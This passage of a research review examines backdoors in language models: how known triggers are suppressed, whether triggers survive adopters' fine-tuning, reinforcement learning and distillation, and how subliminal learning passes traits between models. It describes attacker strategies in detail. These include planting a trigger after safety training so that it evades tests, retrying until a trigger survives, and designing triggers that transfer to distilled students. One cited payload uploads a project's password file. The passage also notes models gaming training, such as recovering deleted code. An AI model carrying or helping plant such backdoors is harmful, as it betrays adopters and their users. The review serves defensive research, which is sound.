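A backdoor becomes much easier to suppress once trainers know the trigger, because they can put it in the training data with the right response. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. For questions that a model got right without the hint, they measured how often adding the hint changed its answer to the hinted one. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 questions that contained such hints, paired with correct reasoning and the right answer.

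| Model | Before planting | After planting | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.1% | 70.3% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.8% | 71.9% | 3.9% |

Both models ended up less easily misled than they had been before anyone tampered with them. But not every method worked, even when the trigger was known. Reinforcement learning alone left the Qwen model flipping 74.8% of the time and cut its accuracy on ordinary questions from 46.8% to 25.1%.

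Some apparent failures to replicate *Sleeper Agents* tested this easier case instead. In March 2026 the GitHub user hoeksemaa planted the hostile phrase in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, removed it with one pass through 1,000 examples, and concluded that small models don't resist removal. But the clean-up examples appear to have been the original ones with the hostile answers replaced by good ones, so they would have included the tag, whereas Anthropic's safety training never included it.

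A trainer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can try planting a second one, with a known trigger and a harmless response, and then training that one away. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests this method in 115 experiments on fine-tuned agents. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training it away removed almost all of the rest. When the agents had up to four backdoors at once, ordinary fine-tuning erased only about 36% of them, but removing one known backdoor still removed 52 of the 60 others planted alongside it.

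These are the most encouraging results for a defender who doesn't know the trigger. But the researchers knew the original triggers, so they could check whether the treatment had worked. An adopter who treated a suspect model this way would see normal behavior before and after, and could not measure whether anything had changed. The researchers had also fine-tuned the backdoored agents themselves, so the method might do worse against a backdoor that a developer had reinforced at every stage of training.

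### When the developer runs the safety training

In all of these experiments, one party plants a trigger and another, at least in principle, tries to train it out. When the original developer plants the trigger, the same organisation controls both steps. Astral Codex Ten remarks that a company planting a trigger on purpose might not do harmlessness training at all.

A developer hiding a trigger would probably still give the model safety training, because few adopters would want a chatbot that insults people or helps with crimes. John Burden, in a video script explaining the Anthropic study, imagines a company releasing helpful AI tools that make deliberate errors only inside a rival's network. The tools would have to be good enough for the rival to want them. The company could finish safety training first and plant the trigger afterwards. The trigger would then not have to survive any safety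 training before release, and the company could run its normal safety tests to check that the model still refused the requests it should.

If the developer prefers to plant the trigger earlier, it can keep trying until one survives. The erratic results on open models make it hard for researchers to find a general rule, but they don't stop a developer who needs only one success. If each independent attempt had a 20% chance of producing a backdoor that survived, ten attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one.

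The developers of Gaperon, a family of English and French models, openly planted harmless triggers in their own models. They added sequences of three Latin words to the pretraining data that make the models switch from English into French or German. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the triggers worked at least 98% of the time in the versions with 8 and 24 billion parameters, and over 89% of the time in the smallest. Each trigger sequence appeared only once among trillions of training tokens. This is good evidence that a developer can plant a trigger during pretraining that still works at the end, though safety training has no reason to discourage switching languages.

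Planting the trigger last also has drawbacks. Narrow training on a finished model can damage its other abilities, and both of the models that Syros and colleagues backdoored lost points on coding benchmarks. The versions saved before the final stage are also clean, so if the developer has published one, or an employee leaks it, investigators can compare it with the released model. Planting the trigger in pretraining leaves no clean version behind, but the trigger then has to survive all the later training. The developer can avoid this tradeoff if it keeps every earlier version to itself.

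## Does a trigger survive an adopter's own fine-tuning?

An adopter's fine-tuning usually weakens a trigger but often fails to remove it. In recent experiments, attack success rates after later training have ranged from almost zero to 100%. Much of the difference seems to come from how long the adopter trains and whether the model learns anything new from the data. The original developer controls neither, but many adopters train on public datasets, so it can fine-tune its own model on the same data as an adopter would and check whether the trigger survives.

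### A coding agent's trigger after two rounds of training

In a paper from October 2026, Zhan and colleagues played the attacker and planted a trigger in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a short comment in the code or task description that an agent reads as it works. The payload was a command that uploads the file where a software project keeps its passwords and access keys. They assumed the attacker knows what kind of work the adopter plans for the model and which software will run the agent, but never sees the adopter's training data.

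They then took the role of an adopter who wants an agent that repairs software. They gave each model 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 records of agents making successful repairs. Next, they trained it for 150 steps of reinforcement learning on other repair tasks, with full reward for fixing the problem and partial reward for a change that resembled the correct one. To test how much of the trigger's effect remained, they gave each model 100 partly finished tasks containing the trigger and checked what the model did next.

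Before the adopter's training, all three models issued the command every time. The researchers also tested versions they had prepared before release to withstand later training.

| Model | Ordinary trigger after fine-tuning (%) | Ordinary trigger after reinforcement learning (%) | Persistent version after fine-tuning (%) | Persistent version after reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
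| 3 billion parameters | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion parameters | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion parameters | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the trigger's weakening. But even the weakest result, a 7% leak rate, could be useful to a saboteur, because an agent may come across the trigger many times. If the chances are independent, an agent that meets the trigger ten times will leak the file at least once about half the time. The measurements are also rough, since a result of 7% on 100 test prompts is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%.

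Reinforcement learning hardly changed the trigger, but it can't have changed the weights much either, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that the trigger would survive. The step size was a hundredth of the one used in supervised fine-tuning, and there were a twentieth as many steps. With the type of optimiser the researchers used, each update moves a weight by roughly the step size, so reinforcement learning could move a weight only about one two-thousandth as far as supervised fine-tuning could. An adopter who does far more reinforcement learning might get a different result.

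In a second test, Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the earliest possible point in each task. The 30-billion-parameter model's attack success rate then rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That is a difference of six responses in 100, and the smaller models with the ordinary trigger showed no such rise. The researchers say they don't know whether the increase would happen again. If it did, it would be alarming, because it would suggest that ordinary training can revive a fading trigger.

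### A surviving trigger in a damaged model

Planting the trigger cut the largest model's score on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task test of fixing real software bugs, from 33.7% to 6.7%. The adopter's training did not restore the score, which was 4.7% afterwards.

A 30-billion-parameter coding model that solves one task in fifteen would attract few adopters, even if the developer hid the clean version's score. The results at this size therefore show a trigger surviving in a model that hardly anyone would have chosen. Nobody knows whether fine-tuning would have weakened the trigger faster or more slowly in a model that performed normally.

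The smaller models don't help much with this question because the original versions, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, solved none of the 300 tasks and so had no measurable ability to lose. Zhan and colleagues found that the persistent versions did about as well as the ordinary backdoored ones after the adopter's training, and they treat this as a sign that making a backdoor persistent reduces performance little further. That is a fair reading of the scores, but both models in the comparison were already damaged.

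As released, the persistent version of the 7-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command on about 5% of prompts that did not contain the trigger. An adopter who watched it take 20 ordinary actions would have had a 64% chance of seeing an unexplained upload of passwords. After the adopter's fine-tuning, the model never issued the command in 100 tests without the trigger. An adopter should therefore test a model both before and after fine-tuning it, because fine-tuning can stop these misfires while leaving much of the trigger in place.

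### Why ordinary training wears a trigger away

Zhan and colleagues explain the erosion with a formula for what one ordinary training update does to the trigger:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trig}}(\theta') \;\approx\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{trig}}(\theta)\;-\;\eta\; G_{\text{trig}}\cdot G_{\text{ord}}$$

This is the same relation that applies to safety training, written in terms of loss. The trigger loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{trig}}$, is low when the model is likely to produce the payload in response to the trigger. The weights are $\theta$ before the update and $\theta'$ after it, $\eta$ is again the step size, and $G_{\text{trig}}$ and $G_{\text{ord}}$ are the gradients of the hidden and ordinary tasks.

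The effect of fine-tuning on the trigger depends on whether the two gradients agree. If they point in broadly similar directions, their inner product is positive, and learning the ordinary task also strengthens the trigger. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the inner product is negative and the trigger loss rises. If the two tasks are unrelated, the inner product is close to zero and the trigger stays as it was.

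The gradients might conflict in a coding agent because the adopter's data teaches the model to choose a sensible next command in thousands of situations, many of them almost identical to the triggered ones except for one comment. As sensible commands become more likely in general, they probably become slightly more likely when that comment is present too. The researchers measured a slight conflict in all three models with the ordinary trigger. It was smallest in the 7-billion-parameter model, which also kept the most of its trigger, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

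Small conflicts between the adopter's fine-tuning and the trigger add up over many updates. The trigger loss is the negative logarithm of the payload's probability, so it is zero when the payload is certain. In an invented example, the loss starts near zero and each update raises it by 0.0005 on average. After 300 updates the loss is 0.15, and the payload still has a probability of about 86%. After 3,000 updates the loss is 1.5 and the probability is about 22%. If each update raised the loss by half as much, the probability after 3,000 updates would be about 47%. An adopter who trains briefly and one who trains at length could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same trigger.

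The trigger's initial strength also matters. When the payload is already almost certain, $G_{\text{trig}}$ is close to zero, so the first updates have little effect on the trigger. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of one model in which the two gradients agreed about equally but the triggers differed in strength. After fine-tuning, the weakest triggers still worked 23% of the time and the strongest up to 95%. When they compared triggers of about equal strength, the triggers generally survived better when the gradients agreed more. Each comparison held the other factor only approximately constant, so the results are good evidence that both factors matter but not a precise measure of either.

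The formula describes one small step from a known starting point. Both gradients change during training, and in the experiments the attack success rate rose and fell as training went on. Nobody can use the formula to predict what will remain after 3,000 updates.

### Old lessons and new ones

Zhan and colleagues found that training the 7-billion-parameter model for longer did little to weaken its ordinary trigger until they used new data. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records lowered the attack success rate only from 20% to 17%. A further 3,100 updates on 4,871 records that were new to the model then lowered it to 2%.

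The reason may be the same as for pirate training. Under the formula, familiar examples leave $G_{\text{ord}}$ small, and new ones make it large again. However, the new records showed failed repairs, which an adopter would not normally want an agent to imitate, and the researchers did not show that the model stayed useful. The failed repairs may also have weakened the trigger for some reason other than being new.

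The same idea helps explain a surprising result in *Malice in Agentland*, which tested a backdoored web-browsing agent that leaked what its user was trying to do. The researchers fine-tuned the agent on the data they had used to plant the trigger, minus the poisoned examples. They considered this a strong defense because it corrects the model in a setting it already knows. The trigger still worked 100% of the time after thousands of clean examples. The agent had already learned most of what those examples could teach it, so they may have been a poor choice for a defender.

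Zhan and colleagues' earlier experiments, in which the attacker's and adopter's data partly overlapped, also fit this pattern. The ordinary trigger kept an attack success rate of 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter one, compared with 20% and 8% when the data were kept separate. A persistent version kept 80% and 74%. When they combined it with another team's method for making triggers last, the 7-billion-parameter model produced the payload in every test after supervised fine-tuning.

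The overlap is realistic because all the coding records came from a public collection, and an original developer could easily guess that some adopters would use it. An adopter with private data has an advantage if that data differs enough from the developer's.

### Why the experiments disagree

The studies that bear most directly on an adopter's training gave very different results.

| Experiment | What the later training taught | What happened to the trigger |
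|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Software repair | Still worked 7% to 20% of the time, or 21% to 74% in persistent versions |
| *Malice in Agentland* | Customer service and other tool use | Still worked more than 90% of the time |
| *Malice in Agentland* | Web browsing | Still worked 100% of the time |
| Wen and colleagues | Sorting news stories by topic | Still worked about 40% of the time |
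| *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* | A second planted trigger | Usually disappeared, but sometimes survived or set off a different payload |

The amount of training explains some of the disagreement. Zhan and colleagues used eight records in each of their 3,000 updates, so the model went through its 5,000 records nearly five times. The customer-service agent in *Malice in Agentland* had at most 5,000 clean examples. Only 70 of them involved airline bookings, the task the researchers tested, and the rest covered general use of software tools.

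The two teams also counted success differently. Zhan and colleagues looked at a single action, while *Malice in Agentland* counted a success if the agent leaked data at any point in a task. An agent with a 20% chance of leaking data each time it meets the trigger has a 67% chance of leaking something if it meets the trigger five times. So the gap between 20% and 90% may be smaller than it looks.

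*Malice in Agentland* also tested reinforcement learning, on a separate version of the customer-service agent. Three passes through 200 clean tasks raised the agent's task completion rate from 35.4% to 45.3%, which shows that the training affected the model, but the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in those tasks, so the training never penalised the payload. The result agrees with Zhan and colleagues' finding.

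The choice of trigger affects how firmly the model learns it, and probably how long it lasts. In *Malice in Agentland*, a trigger written as natural accessibility text, which describes a web page for screen readers, worked 98.2% of the time. A string of random identifiers of the same length, planted with the same amount of data, worked only 8.4% as a trigger. If firmly learned triggers last longer, as Zhan and colleagues found, the random string should also fade sooner, but *Malice in Agentland* did not test this.

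The payload matters for a similar reason. A payload that leaks data barely interferes with ordinary work, because the agent can carry on with its task afterward. When *Malice in Agentland* instead tested a payload that sent the agent to another website, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks.

Wen and colleagues tested a model whose payload was to recite its system prompt whenever an input was long enough. After the model was fine-tuned to sort news stories by topic, the payload still appeared about 40% of the time. It should have been quite vulnerable to this training, because some of the stories were probably long enough to meet the trigger condition, and the model would have been learning to respond to them by naming a topic instead of reciting the prompt. The model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a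 clean start, so an adopter checking how well it sorted would have noticed nothing.

Model size does not explain the differences. The trigger survived best in Zhan and colleagues' middle-sized model. Li and colleagues tested several kinds of attack under the same conditions and also found that the attacks' success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size.

### Triggers that change their payload

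*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, published in August 2026, found outcomes that a single attack success rate would not show. Planting a second trigger, with its own payload, in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen agent erased just over half of the original backdoors. The triggers included place names, internet addresses, languages and formal writing, and the payloads included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money.

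About 15% of the original backdoors persisted fully and 10% partly. In another 19%, the original trigger still worked but set off the new payload. For example, a place name that used to make the agent delete a file might instead make it transfer money. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original payload never fully persisted.

An ordinary adopter can't use these percentages to predict what will happen, because ordinary adopters don't plant triggers in their own models. But the rerouted cases show that a model can keep recognizing a trigger after losing the original payload. The researchers also looked inside one agent whose behavior they had restored to normal. When the old trigger appeared, the agent did its intended task, but traces of the trigger remained in its middle layers.

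A low attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that the whole backdoor is gone. In the pirate-talking Llama models, a suppressed trigger could return when someone trained the model again. An adopter who fine-tunes a model several times could, in principle, weaken a trigger at one stage and partly restore it at the next.

### When the adopter's data contains the trigger

In most of these experiments, the adopter's data did not include the trigger. That assumption is reasonable for a random string, but much less reasonable for the triggers that would best identify a chosen organisation.

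Suppose the trigger is a ministry's own codebase. If the ministry fine-tunes the model on its code, every example will pair the trigger with competent code. The trainers will unknowingly correct the model just as defenders do when they know the trigger. That correction took only 1,000 examples in the experiment with misleading hints. Even if the trigger were a rarer clue that appeared in only 2% of the ministry's files, a set of 5,000 examples would include about 100 corrections.

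Wen and colleagues provide indirect evidence about the effect of 100 corrections. They added 100 inputs of the trigger length, with correct answers, to the data they used to plant the trigger. The attack success rate fell to 78.1% when the trigger was an exact length, but was still 94.9% when it was any length above a threshold. Because they added the corrections during planting, the effect on a finished trigger might be larger or smaller. But broad triggers seem to tolerate some contradiction, perhaps because 100 examples cover only a small part of a broad condition.

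A trigger that is common in the target's work is more likely to fire, but the target's own fine-tuning is also more likely to remove it. A saboteur could avoid this problem by using a future date, which the target's existing data can't contain, but a date wouldn't limit the attack to one target, such as a ministry. A saboteur might also have the most success against organisations that use the model as downloaded or fine-tune it on somebody else's data.

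Reinforcement learning on the target's own code would work differently, because the model would encounter the trigger and produce the payload during training. The result would depend on how the adopter scored the model's work. If the score depended only on whether the code passed its tests, code with a hidden flaw that passed them would earn full reward, and training could strengthen the trigger. If the score also penalised unnecessary code, the payload might lower it, and someone reading a sample of the model's work might notice the payload.

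### How much adopters actually train

The adopter's training in these experiments was small compared with what some companies do. The best-documented example is Cursor's Composer 2. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor continued pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code, then did a short round of supervised fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The reinforcement learning updated all of the model's weights.

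VentureBeat reported that Cursor's Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing. Cursor's own training would then have used about three times as much computing as the base model's. Moonshot described Cursor's work as "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), which also suggests a lot of training.

According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor built the next version on the same release of Kimi K2.5 but used 25 times as many synthetic training tasks as it had for Composer 2. Cursor states on its *Composer* page that its own training accounted for 85% of the computing and the base model for the rest.

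These shares probably exaggerate how much the model changed. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computing to have the model attempt tasks, and only part to adjust the weights. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes individual updates as small enough that the changes to a trillion-parameter model fit into a few gigabytes. The company has not said how the computing divides between pretraining and reinforcement learning, which matters if supervised training on new data causes most of a trigger's erosion.

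There is no public evidence that Kimi K2.5 contains a planted trigger. If it did, I would expect Cursor's training to have weakened an ordinary trigger considerably in its coding model, because continued pretraining on a large amount of new code looks like the treatment that worked best on Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model. This is an extrapolation, since Kimi K2.5 is 35 times the size of the largest model they tested. A trigger that the developer had reinforced throughout the original training might also last longer, and Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger survived every later stage of training even without such reinforcement.

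Cursor also watched how its models behaved during training. It noticed Composer 2 leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and added rewards to correct such problems. While training Composer 2.5, it used AI monitoring tools to catch the model recovering deleted code from leftover files instead of rewriting it. Monitoring like this might catch an obvious payload, but only if the trigger appears during training.

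Few companies train a model nearly as heavily as Cursor did. A typical adopter might fine-tune a model to summarize support cases, or train a small adapter and leave the original weights alone. An adapter can suppress a trigger while it is in use, but removing the adapter restores the original model and its trigger. A developer that wanted to reach many organisations would probably find most of its victims among those that change the model least. Organisations that train as heavily as Cursor would be much less predictable targets.

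Cursor may soon stop relying on another developer's weights. Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models Its Own Coding Tool*, reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August and that Cursor has told the House committees it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported at the end of November that the product is now called Grok Build. Cursor said in its announcement of Composer 2.5 that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much computing. A model trained from scratch inherits no weights in which an earlier developer could have hidden a trigger, although it may still learn from text that other models wrote.

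## Does a trigger pass to models distilled from a backdoored one?

A student model usually learns its teacher's trigger if the trigger appears often enough in the distillation prompts. If it never appears, an ordinary trigger hardly ever passes through generated text, but it can partly pass through the teacher's output probabilities. Unlike a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model, the student starts with its own clean weights, so anything it inherits must come through the teacher's outputs.

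### What the student learns from

In the simplest kind of distillation, the adopter collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and fine-tunes the student on the answers. This requires only the teacher's text, so it works even when the teacher can be reached only through an online service. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's reasoning this way, as Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues note in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026).

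An adopter who runs an open-weight teacher can also see the probability it gives to every possible next token. The student can then learn to match the whole list by making this sum as small as possible at each position:

$$\sum_{v} P_T(v)\,\log\frac{P_T(v)}{P_S(v)}$$

Here $P_T(v)$ and $P_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$. The sum is zero only when the two probabilities are equal for every token. In on-policy distillation, a newer variant, the student generates the answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token.

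Agent transcripts are also generated text, but they record commands and tool results as well as answers. They may include files, web pages and dates that nobody typed into a prompt, so a trigger can appear in more places.

A teacher model's output probabilities carry much more information about it than its text does. Suppose planting a trigger raises the chance that the teacher refuses an ordinary request from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the teacher writes 3,000 answers, there is only about a 26% chance that any of them is a refusal. A student trained on the probabilities gets evidence of the hundredfold rise from every answer.

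### How often a rare trigger would appear

Suppose an adopter distils a model on 100,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use. The table shows how many of those prompts would contain the trigger, and how many the adopter would have to collect to get 150 that do.

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Expected number in 100,000 | Chance of at least one | Prompts needed for about 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
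| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | nearly 100% | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | nearly 100% | 150,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 150 million |

The figure of 150 comes from *Inherited or Learned?* by Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), who distilled a Qwen teacher into a student with 0.5 billion parameters on 3,000 prompts. The student learned to respond to a trigger at the end of the prompt when 150 prompts contained it, but not when 60 (2%) did. The experiment can't show whether the number of triggered prompts matters or their share of the total. If the number matters, a trigger like Norvale's, which appears in one task in 10,000, might pass to the student in a very large distillation run. If the share has to be above 2%, the trigger would never pass to a student distilled on random prompts.

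If the intended target does the distilling, its prompts are more likely to contain the trigger than random prompts are. A ministry that fine-tunes a backdoored model on its own code tends to correct the backdoored behavior, but if it asks the model to write answers about that code, the answers will contain the payload and the student model will learn it. A date trigger would similarly affect any adopter who records transcripts after that date. Because nearly every example would contain the payload, the student would probably learn to produce it all the time, and the adopter would have many chances to notice it.

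### When the prompts contain the trigger

Sumit and colleagues used teacher models with 3 or 4 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The trigger was a two-letter string that produced a fixed refusal. When the trigger came at the end of 150 of the 3,000 prompts, the student models refused 95% to 97% of triggered requests. When it was at random positions, the rate was 79% for Gemma, 47% for Llama and 16% for Qwen.

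Some of the students' backdoor behavior came from the training examples rather than the teacher. The researchers also trained students with no teacher, on human-written answers plus the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered prompts. The Llama and Gemma students learned the end-of-prompt trigger almost as well as the distilled ones. The Qwen student refused only about 10% of the time, compared with 62% when it learned from the teacher's text and 95% when it also saw the teacher's probabilities. The distilled Llama student's result alone therefore doesn't show that the backdoor came from the teacher, because the student could have learned it from the examples.

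On-policy distillation needs fewer triggered prompts. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested four teacher–student pairs, the largest of which had Qwen3-32B as the teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen. With the trigger in 0.5% of prompts, the attack success rate for harmful requests ranged from 31.7% to 71.7%. The researchers also compared methods on a pair of 3-billion-parameter Llama models, with the trigger in 2% of prompts.

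| Distillation method | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Teacher's text only | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Probabilities along the teacher's text | 61.7% | 8.3% |

The trigger passed to the student to a similar extent even when Fu and colleagues discarded every harmful answer the student wrote during training. When they gave the student the same averaged teacher probabilities for the triggered and untriggered versions of a prompt, the difference in its behavior almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the trigger passed through the probabilities. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026), a related study of models that read images, found that the teacher's probabilities were not enough to start the transfer when few prompts were poisoned.

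The best defense Fu and colleagues tried was to replace unusual words in a prompt with synonyms and check whether the teacher's probabilities changed sharply. If they did, the student learned from the teacher's response to the reworded prompt instead. This reduced the attack success rate from 89.2% to 15.0%. But the defense is designed for triggers that are rare words, so it might do little when the trigger is a topic or a kind of user.

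The false trigger rates are less encouraging for a saboteur. A rate of 15.8% is far above the 0.2% that ruined the Norvale scheme. The Qwen students in the experiment by Sumit and colleagues also refused 44% of requests that ended in a two-letter string other than the trigger. A trigger can therefore become much easier to discover when it passes to a student. The original developer can't test for this before releasing the teacher, because the student doesn't exist yet.

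Transcripts that show the payload are very effective at passing a backdoor to a student model. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Qwen agents acquired backdoors from a mix of normal transcripts and ones in which a teacher agent met a trigger and carried out the payload. The triggers worked about 100% of the time, with a false trigger rate of about 0%. The result doesn't measure how often an unsuspecting adopter would collect such transcripts.

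A teacher model's transcripts can plant a backdoor in a student even if the teacher has none. *Malice in Agentland* (2026) also covers attackers who tamper with what a teacher agent observes while someone records its work. The student then learns to leak data by training on the teacher's reaction. Adopters who distil from a trusted model therefore still have to check the websites and files it reads.

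### When the trigger never appears

Mansurov and colleagues tested this case most directly. They planted triggers in a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher, which then refused 98.5% to 100% of triggered requests. They distilled each teacher into two students of the same family, one the same size and one smaller, using 3,000 examples with no triggered refusals. The examples were either ordinary questions with answers or sequences of numbers. The table gives the average refusal rate on triggered prompts across four triggers and four students.

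| What the student learned from | Refusals when the trigger was present |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 2.2% |
| Teacher's number sequences | 2.1% |
| Teacher's written answers | 1.3% |
| Probabilities on number sequences | 9.9% |
| Probabilities on written answers | 31.0% |

In this experiment, students picked up much of the backdoor from the teacher's probabilities but none of it from the teacher's text. The researchers also trained teachers on the answers to a science benchmark, and that knowledge did pass through text. Students gained 4.8 percentage points on average from written answers and 3.2 from numbers alone. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that benchmark training changes a teacher's outputs in many places, whereas a good trigger changes them only when it is present.

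De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found less transfer through probabilities in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*. They distilled six backdoored versions of Llama 2 into clean copies of the model, using a common set of instructions. With the trigger present, none of the students complied with more than 6% of harmful requests. One teacher had complied with 93.3%, but its student complied with only 2.0%. The other five teachers had complied with between 10% and 37%, so they had less of this behavior to pass on. The payload may also matter, because a student with safety training can already refuse requests but has to overcome that training to help with a crime.

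Sumit and colleagues likewise found almost no transfer without triggered prompts, but they counted a refusal only if it began with the teacher's exact words. By a similar measure, every student in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment scored 0%, including one that refused 85.5% of triggered requests according to an AI judge. The students had learned to refuse in different words from the teacher's. An auditor who searches a student's answers for the teacher's exact payload could miss a transferred backdoor for the same reason.

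A developer that expects people to distil its model can choose a trigger that passes more easily to the distilled models. *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (2024) gave an early example, in which triggers designed to transfer reached student models through clean data. According to De Muri and colleagues, the paper studied text classification and assumed that the attacker knew the distillation data.

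De Muri and colleagues extended the idea to models that write text. Their triggers combined several words that are common separately but rarely occur together. The full trigger hardly ever appears in the distillation data, but the individual words do, and each slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities toward the payload. The researchers removed every prompt containing any of the words, then gradually restored those prompts, and the transfer grew stronger as they did.

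These triggers worked up to about 60% of the time in students. They usually worked best when the researchers chose the words with the adopter's dataset in mind, as a developer often could. Mansurov and colleagues got their 85.5% result with a trigger of this kind, but the same trigger worked at most 3% of the time in students that learned only from text.

But triggers made of common words can also cause damage that is easy to notice even when the trigger is absent. One Qwen student complied with 63.3% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 45.3% when it was absent, so anyone who ran a basic safety test before adopting the model would have rejected it.

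### Subliminal learning

In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they told a teacher to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B.

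The effect was strong when the teacher and student came from the same base model and mostly absent otherwise. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why. Suppose both start with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's training changes them by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ describe how much a small change in the weights changes the model's outputs on the distillation data. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

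$$d \approx \eta\, J^{\top}J\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d\cdot\Delta \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is again the step size. The student therefore moves toward the teacher or at right angles to it, but never away, whatever the distillation data is about. The condition is that they share the same starting weights. Without it, the same change to the weights can mean something different in each model, and the result no longer follows. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, points out that the theorem settles whether transfer can happen but not how much of it there will be.

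Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image classifier. Madl describes a version in which the teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits and has a few spare outputs that the task doesn't use. A student with the same starting weights learns only to copy those spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognises digits well above chance, even though it saw none in training.

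The formula also suggests why a precise trigger is hard to pass on. If the part of $\Delta$ that creates the trigger has no effect on outputs when the trigger is absent, $J$ maps that part to zero, so the student's first step doesn't move it toward the trigger. A trigger that doesn't appear in the data can therefore pass to the student only if it changes the teacher's ordinary outputs at least slightly.

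Later experiments found that a trait can pass from teacher to student without a shared starting model, but the effect is much weaker. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that had been told to love cats. The Qwen student then named cats as its favorite in 57% to 80% of answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training.

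*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) separated the things that two copies of a model share. It used small Pythia models, most with 160 million parameters, and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| What the teacher and student shared | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
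|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same family but different size | 18% | 1.9 |

Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they updated all of a student's weights. This is evidence against the suggestion in the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from training with small adapters.

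Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that a student can also learn a planted trigger. This requires learning both a behavior and when to produce it, whereas a preference for owls is always present. They trained three teachers, all versions of Qwen3.5-9B, to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name. Each teacher produced number sequences with no names or French in them, and a fresh copy of the original model learned from the teacher's probabilities for those sequences. The teachers answered in French for 95.5% of prompts with a female name, and the students for 23.5% on average. The students never answered in French when the name was male or there was no name.

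That is the clearest evidence so far that a trigger can pass through unrelated data. But the conditions favored transfer, because the students had the same starting weights as the teacher and the researchers kept only the half of the answers that were most characteristic of the teacher. The three students' rates also varied widely, from 15.0% to 38.8%.

The trigger was much harder to pass on through text alone. A student that saw only the numbers needed 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many as the others. It first answered a triggered prompt in French after about 3.4 million examples, and its rate of French answers to such prompts rose to 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. Mansurov and colleagues may have found no transfer through text because their students had only 3,000 examples. Their result is reassuring about small distillation runs, but it is weak evidence about runs with millions of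 examples.

Madl tested a different kind of conditional behavior, a tendency to agree with users' false claims. The student acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect even though its training signal excluded the words that express agreement or correction. However, the training data included false claims, so the student had encountered the condition during training.

### Which students are most exposed

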